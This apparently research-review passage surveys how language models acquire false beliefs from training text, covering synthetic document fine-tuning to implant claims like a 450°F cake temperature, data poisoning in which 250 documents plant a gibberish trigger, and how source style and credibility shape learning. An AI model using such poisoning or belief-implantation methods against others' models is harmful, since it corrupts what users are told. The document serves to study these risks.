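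The mechanism also requires false statements to cluster in real documents. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events marked as certainly false occurred together in the same news article about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because such a mark usually means that the article says the event did not happen, not that the writer made an error. Llama 3 8B, an existing model, did behave as the hypothesis predicts when tested with prompts. The probability it gave to the correct answer in the next sentence was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

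*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents a later, more general version of the persona idea. It argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

### What is true and what sounds true

A model could also learn to recognise plausible statements rather than true ones, since the two usually coincide. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested for this in copies of Olmo 3 and Apertus, another open family of models, saved at different points in pretraining. Each prompt began with claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", each followed by the correct verdict. The prompt ended with one of 287 surprising truths, such as that Mercury's day is longer than its year, or one of 277 common misconceptions,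 such as "Frogs are reptiles". Plausibility fits all the opening verdicts, so a model that has learned to judge plausibility will get the final claim wrong.

As they trained, the models switched back and forth between favoring plausibility and favoring truth, sometimes abruptly, even after trillions of tokens. The size of such swings is clearest in another of the study's tests, where the answers to a series of sums run 1, 2, 3 and so on until the last sum breaks the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout pretraining.

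The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for the swings in the models' answers. A single further training step hardly changed the answers, and averaging five saved copies of a model reduced the swings without removing them. The researchers suspect that general solutions compete with shallow ones for the model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which kind the model uses. Larger models found the general solution more often, but they also returned to shallow ones at times.

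The truth test may be flawed. The sample prompt for surprising truths opens with two false claims, and the one for misconceptions opens with two true claims. Unless the remaining examples are mixed, a model could fail by repeating the verdict it has just seen, without judging plausibility. The test also covers only settled questions. Even so, it gives some reason to doubt that a model that can tell true from false will always do so with claims that sound right, such as the claim that a big trial settled the magnesium question years ago.

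### From arithmetic to a disputed question

Krestnikov's results suggest that training has no built-in defence against a false theory shared by many users of a forum, for example that magnesium helps everyone sleep because nearly everyone lacks it. The users may word it differently, but they all give the same answer, so the model's probability isn't split among competing answers. The theory also makes their answers predictable. Someone who holds it will say that magnesium works for students, shift workers and new parents, and a model can learn this pattern. A hundred users would probably do less damage if each had a different misconception.

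Under the persona hypothesis, a model could have a partial defence. If believers in the theory also tend to make errors that the rest of the training text contradicts, the model could learn to associate the theory with unreliable authors. It would be much harder to spot a user who overstates only the magnesium evidence and is right about everything else. Writing style might also help, although confident, well-written comments can be wrong.

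There is some experimental evidence on how contradictory text affects models' answers about established facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained existing models on mixtures of a true answer and one consistent false answer. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time when it made up a tenth of the mixture, and more than 55% of the time when it made up nine-tenths.

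Arithmetic differs from disputed science in ways that could make models either more or less vulnerable. Correct algebra follows rules that a model can learn from thousands of other problems. Whether magnesium improves sleep doesn't follow from any such rule, so even the modest advantage over random errors may not carry over. But a false scientific theory usually has consequences that other text contradicts. When Krestnikov added problems in which a false rule has to agree with other calculations, pair accuracy at 86 million parameters rose from 51% to about 60%. Krestnikov never measured the share for this version, though, so the rise may again be due to splitting.

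The algebra corpora also contain no arguments like that of the fifth commenter in the magnesium thread, who says another answer is wrong and explains why. These experiments therefore show what happens when a model is trained on conflicting answers with no discussion of the conflict, but they reveal little about the effect of corrections.

The biggest difference is that a contested question has no agreed correct answer. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field accept, which excludes contested questions. The closest match is Krestnikov's coherent corpus, which contains two consistent systems and nothing in the text to show which is correct. The models' preference between them depended on how often each appeared. If sleep researchers were evenly divided and forum users favoured magnesium by four to one, a model that behaved the same way would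 lean towards magnesium in proportion to how much forum text it was trained on.

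## Further training on false claims, how much it takes and how deep it goes

Krestnikov's models had learned no algebra before training on the two competing systems. A commercial model has already learned a good deal of science, so a new false claim has to compete with that earlier training. To measure how much text it takes to overcome it, researchers fine-tune existing models on claims known to be false.

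### Implanting a claim with synthetic documents

The main method is synthetic document fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model from Meta. One claim was that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450°F (232°C), when it is 350°F (177°C).

The process starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then lists types of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It comes up with ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them once. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million in total, and costs roughly $80 per claim.

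The researchers mix these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put the same short tag in front of each synthetic document. Without these steps, the trained model tends to bring up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations. They then train the model to predict the next token in the mixture, as in pretraining, but adjust only a small set of added weights.

The 24 claims fall into four grades of plausibility. Some concern events after the model's training data ends, so nothing in that data contradicts them. Others are false versions of earlier events. "Subtle" claims are technical falsehoods that sound right, and "egregious" ones contradict basic science or history.

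### Three tests of belief depth

A model that answers "450°F" when asked about cakes may have learned only to repeat a phrase. Slocum and colleagues therefore used three kinds of test to measure what they call belief depth.

One test is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For the cake claim, the tasks were to write smart-oven software, write safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature.

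The researchers also tested whether the model would stick to the false claim when challenged. They told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

Finally, they examined the model's internal representations with probes, simple classifiers like those Joshi and colleagues used. They trained a standard probe to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. On a smaller model, they used a stricter probe that was also trained on other implanted claims, to detect any consistent difference between those claims and true statements.

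| Grade | Example | Used in related tasks | Survived challenge | Stricter probe detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Yes, but the untrained model often agreed already | Mostly | Never |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | Mostly | For two of five claims |
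| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Less often | Often not | Yes |

The standard probe classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were the most egregious claims. The stricter probe's success in detecting subtle false claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected that difference instead.

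Reasoning more rarely led the model to reject the false claims it had been trained on. Slocum and colleagues implanted six such claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and asked it to think critically before answering. When asked about the oven temperature for a cake, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Across the claims they tested, the model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

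The trained models also repeated invented evidence. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, and the description behind it cited a fictional researcher and analysis of 14 million trades. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the trained model recommended them and cited the researcher and the analysis as support. The first magnesium comment also relies on a trial that nobody can find.

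Retrieved text had more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned the true account, belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. But a model without the further training also moved towards a false claim when the search returned a false account, so the trained models may simply have followed the retrieved text.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model with an implanted belief may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. There is evidence for the second possibility, as the model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Role-play fits the results less well. When Slocum and colleagues told a model without this training to pretend that a claim was true, it largely dropped the claim when asked to scrutinise its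 reasoning or when a wrong answer could cause harm. In those situations, trained models were much more likely to keep subtle claims and false versions of past events.

A language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either. This is a drawback for contested questions, because the scoring would discard an answer that described both sides of the magnesium question.

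### Dose, variety and prior plausibility

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a false claim to see how much text it takes for a model to believe it. The belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, the models usually gave the false answer to direct questions about subtle claims and earlier events. Belief in egregious claims continued to increase with more documents.

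Repeating documents can partly replace writing new ones. The researchers kept the length of training fixed but used fewer distinct documents, each repeated more often. For the more plausible claims, this did not make the training less effective. For one egregious claim, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%. This matters for web data because developers sometimes repeat pages that their filters rate highly, as Olmo 3's developers did.

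Another experiment trained every model on 40,000 documents but varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. With the fewest prompts, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. More variety hardly changed answers to direct questions, but it made models use the claim much more in related tasks. The three users who restate the magnesium claim therefore probably do less to make a model use it in related tasks than a product page, a news story and a sleep diary that all rely on it.

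Training also worked better when the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another, while their realism mattered much less. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference, which the next section examines. Even disclaimers saying that the documents were false reduced belief only in egregious claims.

The probability a model gave a false claim before this training predicted well how successful the training would be. Slocum and colleagues measured that probability with multiple-choice questions that included the false claim as an option. On most tests, it accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between claims (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of a claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

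By this measure, contested claims should be easier to implant than egregious ones. A model trained on conflicting magnesium trials presumably already assigns a fair probability to the claim that magnesium works, so further training has less to change. The effect would also be harder to measure, as with the claims about recent events, many of which the model agreed with before it had seen any synthetic documents.

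Larger models don't seem less susceptible to training on false claims. In tests of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, training implanted six false claims at least as strongly in the larger models as in the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from the same amount of text.

### Sudden changes during continued training

Churina and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the mixtures of true and false answers described in the previous section, written in several styles, including forum posts and encyclopedia entries. They saved copies of the models throughout training. The models' preferences stayed stable for long stretches and then switched quickly to the false answer, so their preference for it did not grow in proportion to the amount of text.

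When all the training texts gave false answers, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. Each step used four short texts, so the models had seen about 4,000 texts by then, or fewer than 80 per fact if the 52 facts appeared equally often. That is far fewer than the thousands of documents Slocum and colleagues needed.

The two doses aren't comparable, though. Churina and colleagues used much smaller models and trained them only on texts about the tested facts. Their main measure was also easier to shift, since it only measured a model's preference between two short answers.

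The training also damaged the models. Early in training, when asked to justify a false answer, they wrote coherent explanations, for example that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, they still gave the false answers, but their explanations became repetitive and fragmented. Their scores on a common-sense reasoning test fell sharply, while the same kind of training without false answers lowered scores only modestly. Some of the later false answers therefore came from models that no longer worked properly.

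The evenly mixed corpus, in which half of the texts were false, is more informative about conflicting claims. Models trained on it gave the false answer 27 to 33% of the time and typically gave neither answer 25 to 35% of the time, which leaves roughly 40% for the correct answer. Their earlier knowledge, which Krestnikov's models lacked, apparently still gave the correct answer a small advantage.

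Churina and colleagues report that concrete, commonly stated facts shifted further than specialised ones. This seems to conflict with the importance of prior plausibility, since common facts should be harder to change. The false answers in the study were close alternatives, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the fastest animal, which may have made even well-known facts easier to replace.

### Why 250 documents can plant a trigger

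A much smaller number comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

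A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

It doesn't follow that 250 forum posts would change a factual belief. The number of poisoned documents needed probably stays constant because the trigger appears only in those documents. A learner that copied frequencies would see the trigger 250 times, followed by gibberish every time, so it would predict gibberish with near certainty. Adding a billion pages without the trigger wouldn't change that prediction.

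If 250 posts say that a trial settled a question about magnesium and 10,000 other documents answer that question differently, the same learner would give the posts' answer a probability of 250/10,250, or about 2.4%. In this case, adding clean text does dilute the false claim, provided the text covers the same topic.

The behaviours also differ in complexity. Souly and colleagues tested two simple responses, producing gibberish after a fixed phrase and switching from English to German, while a belief has to affect answers to many differently worded questions. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

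A fabricated claim falls between these cases. If forum users invented a name for the magnesium trial, no other page would mention that name, so a few hundred posts might be enough for a model to associate it with the claim. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, and such an association wouldn't show that the model had changed its view of magnesium.

### Posts that take a claim for granted

Forum users often rely on a claim without stating it. Someone might write "forgot my magnesium, so no sleep for me tonight", which makes sense only if magnesium helps people sleep.

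Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, studied this kind of training text, but with six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being capable. For each belief, they generated about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as someone with that belief might respond. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words naming the belief.

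The researchers fine-tuned ten models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on these reactions, one belief at a time. They then gave the models a questionnaire, written by clinicians, that offered six replies to each question, one for each belief. The analysis covered subjects that the training had left out, such as how the model coped with problems or explained events. After training, models chose the reply that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, up from 16.7%. Training on neutral reactions to the same events, which the researchers tried in three of the models, did not have this effect.

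The change also affected unrelated tasks. When they had to answer, models trained on the "incapable" reactions got about as many factual questions right as those trained on the "capable" ones. But when "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both had answered correctly.

Wu and colleagues also found that, in one 8-billion-parameter model, the effect was 22.0 points when the reactions were presented as the model's own replies and 16.5 when the same sentences were presented as another person's thoughts. Replacing some reactions with ones based on a different belief made the trained belief less distinct than replacing them with neutral ones did. Posts that take opposing claims for granted may similarly weaken each other's influence.

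The 343 reactions don't show how much text it would take to teach a model a scientific claim. A model has seen little text that contradicts a new belief about its own character, while other documents may dispute a claim about magnesium. Even after training, the models chose the trained belief on only 31 to 41% of questions. But the experiment suggests that counting only explicit statements of a claim would miss some of the text that supports it.

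### Training compared with prompting

Slocum and colleagues also tried putting each claim in the prompt instead of training the model on it. They had a language model write 20 prompts per claim, making them as convincing as possible, and used the best one. The prompted model applied the claim in related tasks too, but often abandoned it when challenged.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) examined whether a model's answers identify where a claim came from. They placed a false fact in a marked field in the prompt of Qwen3-8B. Without further training, the model often used this fact in its answers but almost always cited the prompt as the source. Their main measure counts an answer as belief only if it uses the fact without citing the prompt.

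They then trained a single model on documents about many false facts, putting each fact in the marked field before its document. When they put new facts in the field, the belief rate on simple questions rose from 9% for the untrained model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model had learned to treat whatever appeared in the field as its own knowledge.

For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned separate models, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The model with the marked field did nearly as well as these models on questions about a fact's consequences and on rough estimates, but it backed down more often when a user said twice that the answer was wrong. The technique also worked less well in a model with 27 billion parameters. That model acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without naming the source at most 20% of the time.

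A chatbot that finds the magnesium thread through a web search can show the user that the claim comes from an unsourced forum comment, and the user can discount it. A model that learned the claim in training may state it as fact, leaving the user no way to see where it came from.

### Concentrated documents and scattered posts

In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, half of the training documents asserted the same claim. Scattered posts make up a far smaller share of a model's training data. In a pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens, 10,000 posts of 500 tokens each would be one part in two million.

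A popular health myth could reach 10,000 pages on the web, but if the share of documents matters rather than the number, its effect depends on how many pages say something else. The trigger experiments suggest that the number matters when nothing competes with the new text, while Krestnikov's and Churina's results suggest that the share matters when there is competing text. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents but did not add any that defended the true answer, so their document counts can't be converted into a number of forum posts.

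The documents are also longer than forum comments, contain more supporting detail and are more consistent with one another, all of which makes a claim easier for a model to learn. A forum comment may state the claim in a single sentence, and an objection may follow it.

Concentrated training has side effects that scattered posts probably would not have. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval. In one example, the model mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages and the tag made these irrelevant mentions rarer but did not eliminate them. The belief stayed about as strong after these changes, so the irrelevant mentions probably don't explain the main results. Sutradhar and Roger also found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and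 things from invented ones.

Fine-tuning also puts the claim at the end of training, shortly before the test, whereas a forum post in the pretraining data may be followed by trillions of other tokens and then by training as an assistant. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching trigger, but this doesn't show how quickly a factual belief would fade.

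Some experiments come closer to the situation on the web. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) uses false posts collected from Facebook instead of machine-written documents, and the posts change a model's answers on the topic without a trigger. It also cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which false documents changed factual preferences during pretraining. According to Souly and colleagues, the poisoned text in that work made up 0.1% of the training data. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, that share would be 10 billion tokens, or 20 million documents the length of those about the 450°F cake.

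## Training experiments on authoritative style and source

The documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant the 450°F claim looked like news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The first magnesium comment, by contrast, is a confident forum post. If models learn more from text that looks authoritative, a claim should affect them more in documents like those than in casual posts, and more in a post written like a research abstract than in a chatty one.

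Training experiments only partly support the idea that authoritative style and source influence what models learn. When two versions of a fact compete in the training text, models tend to slightly favour the more formally written one. They can also learn to favour a source that usually agrees with other text. But in a newer experiment, where all the documents supported the same claim, the credibility of the people and institutions in them made no clear difference.

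### Conflicting biographies

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They then made up a second version of each person with all five facts changed, and wrote the two versions in different styles. For example, a newspaper-style text gives Olivia Hamilton's birthplace as Nanjing, while a novel-style text gives it as Paris.

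Each version appeared in five biographies with different wording. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on the whole set five times over, so it read each version 25 times. Frequency therefore can't explain a preference for either version, and neither can earlier knowledge, since the people didn't exist. The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to short statements of the two versions:

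score(A, B) = (number of comparisons in which version A is more probable) / (number of comparisons).

A score of 50% means no preference. Each fact has only one rival, so this measure avoids the problem with Krestnikov's pair accuracy, where errors were split among many forms.

| Comparison | Score, all five facts | Birth date | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
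| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Good over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 55.7% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 49.5% |

The model favoured both formal styles over both informal ones and had no preference within either pair. The advantage was modest, since the social media version still won about two comparisons in five. The score counts only wins, so it doesn't measure how large the difference in probability was.

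Birth dates account for much of the effect, but this depends on the wording of the test statements. When the researchers rewrote the statements in the style of a novel, the newspaper's score against the novel fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for majors, but the average hardly changed. So the averages are more informative than the figures for single facts, and the model didn't favour newspaper text merely because the test statements resembled it.

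It is less clear that the model was responding to authority. Newspaper-style and novel-style biographies differ in sentence structure and in how plainly they give the facts, as well as in how trustworthy they sound. Li and colleagues also trained models on one style at a time, without any conflicting version. These models still learned the formal texts faster and answered questions about them more accurately, so formal text may simply be easier to learn from.

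The preference also varied in strength between models. In Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, newspaper style beat social media style in 77.3% of comparisons, but good spelling beat poor spelling in only 53.3%. Two Chinese models, tested on Chinese versions of the texts, preferred newspaper style with scores of 57.2% and 60.1%. Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspaper style grew with model size. This suggests larger models might favour formal text more strongly, but none of the models tested was close in size to today's best ones.

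### Agreement with other text

Li and colleagues propose that models favour formal text because it agrees more often with the rest of their training data. A model that learns this pattern can use style as a clue to whether a text will help it predict other texts. The persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues similarly treats formality as one of the features that truthful authors may share.

To test their explanation, Li and colleagues needed a feature with no existing reputation. They began each biography with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers formed two groups, A and B, which always contradicted each other.

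For some of the people, the training set also contained biographies with no newspaper name, and these supported one group more often than the other. If nine of these biographies matched group A and one matched group B, the model could learn that group A was usually right. The remaining people had only one biography from each group, so a preference about them could come only from what the model had learned about the newspapers elsewhere.

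When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference. As the balance shifted towards group A, the model increasingly favoured group A's version of people for whom there was no other evidence. This preference grew over about ten passes through the data, then levelled off.

The same thing happened when all the biographies came from one invented newspaper and the two groups differed only in volume number, with one group below 1,000 and the other above. The model could therefore tell the groups apart without a distinctive name.

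Similar training could undo the preference for formal writing. When newspaper-style and novel-style texts agreed equally often with the other biographies, the model stopped favouring newspaper style. When the novel-style texts agreed nine times as often, it favoured those instead. These results show that agreement can change a model's preference for a style, but not that agreement created the preference during pretraining. Li and colleagues say they couldn't afford to test that.

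Sources can agree with one another and still be wrong. Supplement sites that copy one another would agree very often, and a model could learn to favour their style for the same reason that it favours newspapers.

### Reliable and unreliable tags

In the newspaper experiment, two sources contradicted each other about the same person. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) asked whether a source's record also affects how well a model learns new statements that nothing contradicts. Meta-learning is learning how to learn, and it is "implicit" here because the training procedure did not explicitly aim for it.

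The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models, mainly one with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. In the first stage, they trained the model on questions and answers about these aliases, such as one indicating that xyz was a queen. They also trained it on separate definitions stating which person each alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two meaningless six-character tags.

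One tag was reliable, because the definitions it introduced always matched the answers. The other was unreliable and might, for example, introduce a definition of "abc" as Socrates when, according to the answers, abc had lived in the United Kingdom. A model that inferred who each alias stood for could learn to rely only on definitions with the reliable tag.

The second stage contained only definitions, with new aliases and new people, and no answers to check them against. Apart from a comparison group, half of the aliases came with the reliable tag and half with the unreliable one. This time all the definitions were correct. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions of the experiment.

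The model had learned to predict the definitions about equally well with either tag, but how much it used them to answer questions depended on the tag. Similarly, a model might be able to complete a sentence from a disreputable forum well but draw on it less when someone asks about magnesium.

In another version, the tags were only partly reliable. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, false definitions with that tag influenced the model more than true definitions with the unreliable tag. The model relied on a tag's overall accuracy even where its training answers contradicted the definition. If the same happens with natural text, a false claim in a usually accurate style could influence a model more than a true one in a usually inaccurate style.

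One result doesn't fit this account. The comparison group in the second stage had a tag the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly which person an alias stood for, the model did better with this tag than with the reliable one. They could not explain why, and the order reversed when they trained on the text of both stages together. So the experiment is stronger evidence that a bad record hurts a source than that a good record gives it an advantage over an unknown one.

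Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered two explanations for the effect. One is that learning a definition with the reliable tag changes the model's weights in a direction that also improves its answers about that alias. After some first-stage training, the weight changes from definitions with the reliable tag were closer to that direction than those from definitions with the unreliable tag.

The other explanation is that the model stores definitions from the two sources differently and retrieves mainly the reliable ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify which tag had introduced an alias, using the model's internal state as it answered. The classifier failed with the standard word order but succeeded with another. The model probably wasn't checking where a definition came from before using it. A source can apparently affect what a model learns without leaving a record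 that the model could later report.

The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It weakened when the model processed more texts in each training step, but so did the model's general performance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their datasets toy datasets and say the effect still needs to be reproduced with the kind of text real models learn from.

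### Two news sources that disagree

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a larger effect with direct contradictions. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained unsourced descriptions that matched one outlet or the other. They then tested which outlet's account the model gave for the remaining 20.

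| How often the unsourced descriptions matched TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's account of the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The 60% in the last row is probably mostly noise, since neither outlet was more reliable in that condition and results varied by several percentage points between repetitions. At 75% reliability, the model gave TechNews's account 92% of the time, much more often than TechNews had been right. Its confidence in each answer wasn't necessarily that high, because a model that only leans towards one answer can still give that answer almost every time.

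In the test, the model had to recall the chatbots' tasks, not perform them. Berglund and colleagues also ran early experiments in which the model had to act on the more reliable description, but the results were inconclusive. By the previous section's standards for belief depth, the recall test therefore shows only a preference for that description in the model's direct answers.

### Web addresses in pretraining

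Newer research has used web addresses, a real kind of source label. Much of it builds on an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained models on invented biographies that recurred often enough to be learned, mixed with seven times as much text about people who almost never recurred. This junk text reduced how much useful information the models stored, in some cases by a factor of 20. Putting a special token at the start of each useful text limited the loss to about a factor of two, and the loss disappeared after three times as much training.

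The models learned from training alone which label marked useful text, meaning text whose facts recurred. The biographies in both groups were equally fictional, so the label helped the models prioritise what to memorise but didn't help them distinguish true claims from false ones. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that developers could get a similar benefit by adding domain names such as wikipedia.org to their training documents.

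*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) applies this idea to web addresses, which take no extra work to collect. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with the web address before each document performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion, averaged over nine tasks. Adding a quality score or a topic label instead made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality scores speed up learning if they are fine-grained enough.

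These results make it more plausible that models can use information about sources at a realistic scale. However, the studies measured how quickly models learned in general and did not test sources that contradicted each other. An address could help simply by indicating the topic, vocabulary or format of the page that follows. We therefore can't tell whether a model would favor a claim on a university's site over the opposite claim on a forum.

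### Credible names in synthetic documents

The work on implicit meta-learning led Slocum and colleagues to test whether credible-looking documents implant a false claim more effectively. They had a language model revise their finished set of synthetic documents in four ways, with as few other changes as possible. One version replaced all the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones, and another replaced them with believable fictional ones. A third removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility, and the fourth replaced technical language with everyday language.

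By this measure, the models trained on the first three versions believed the false claims to about the same degree, whether the documents attributed them to a famous university, an invented one or nobody in particular.

Everyday language did weaken belief somewhat on some of the tests. The drop was clearest on a test that gives the model detailed descriptions of the false claim and the true alternative. Those descriptions are highly technical, so a model trained on everyday language may have done worse partly because the wording was unfamiliar. Rewriting the documents in everyday language also changed more of the text than swapping names did, and often made the documents more generic. Slocum and colleagues therefore couldn't tell which change had caused the drop.

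Another study, *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025), shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of style. It described invented events in news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. Models learned to answer questions about the events better from these varied documents than from structured lists of the same facts. The lists presented the facts most directly, but there were fewer of them, so the models saw each one more often. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that documents worked better than plain expository text, even with the same number of tokens. In both cases, variety may have mattered more than how official the text looked.

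### Why the results differ

The experiments that found clear preferences mostly trained models on competing versions of each fact. Li's training data contained equal amounts of text for both versions, so even a slight advantage for one style could determine which version became more probable. In Slocum's credibility test, all the synthetic documents supported the same claim. The only opposing information came from the model's earlier training, and it was the same whichever names the documents used.

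Competition can't be the whole explanation, because Li's model also learned formal text faster when there was no conflict, and Krasheninnikov's second stage contained no conflicting definitions. The amount of training probably matters too. Li's model trained on each version of a biography 25 times, whereas Slocum's models trained on tens of thousands of documents about a single claim. By then many of Slocum's models already believed the claim, and a small advantage is hard to detect when belief is near its maximum.

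Suppose, for example, that a credible source multiplies the odds of a false answer by 1.5. If the model would otherwise give that answer 50% of the time, the rate rises to 60%, but a rate of 95% rises only to 96.6%, a change that an experiment could easily miss. Repeating the credibility test with about 2,000 documents, where belief was only starting to appear, would make a small effect easier to detect.

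The invented tags and newspapers were also much more informative cues than a famous university mentioned in the middle of an article. They came at the start of each text, and the training data made their record of agreement easy to learn. Famous universities appear in both accurate articles and false health stories, and web training data contains plenty of both. The position of the cue may matter too. When Li and colleagues put the newspaper's name at the end of each biography, the model's internal states no longer separated the two groups of newspapers.

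The choice of measure also contributes to the difference in results. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of two short statements, which can reveal a leaning too slight to show up in an answer. Slocum and colleagues judged whether whole answers fit the false claim or the truth. Their model was also newer and about ten times larger than LLaMA-2-7B. Size alone probably doesn't explain why they found no effect from credible names, since Li and Krasheninnikov both found stronger effects in larger models.

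The results are therefore compatible. A source's record or style can affect which of several competing versions of a fact a model learns, while adding credible names to a large amount of consistent text has little further effect. No single experiment has varied the presence of competing versions, the amount of text and the type of cue together, so this explanation is still untested.

### A confident post in technical language

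Suppose the first magnesium commenter writes correct, technical prose about sleep latency and receptor activity, and the fifth replies casually with several spelling mistakes. A small model trained on the thread would probably favor the first comment because of its style. Going by Li's averages, it might favor that comment in about three comparisons out of five, instead of half. This is a rough guide, because Li's figures come from invented biographies and the model would also have been trained on other text about magnesium.

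The number of comments could easily matter more than their style. Four comments support the claim and one opposes it, whereas Li's experiment kept the two versions equally frequent. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) report in *Whose Facts Win?* that repetition can outweigh source credibility when models read conflicting text in a prompt, although training may work differently.

The website's reputation probably wouldn't help a model choose between the claim and the objection, because both are on the same page. A web address added to the training text by the developer applies to the whole thread. To tell the commenters apart, the model would have to rely on their usernames or writing styles. A username could help only if the same person had posted often enough elsewhere for the model to learn their record, much as Berglund's model learned about TechNews.

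Mentioning a big trial at a famous university might not make the comment much more effective either. Slocum's results suggest that such details add little when many documents already support the claim. They are weaker evidence about a single comment, because it provides far less text and the model is further from its maximum level of belief.

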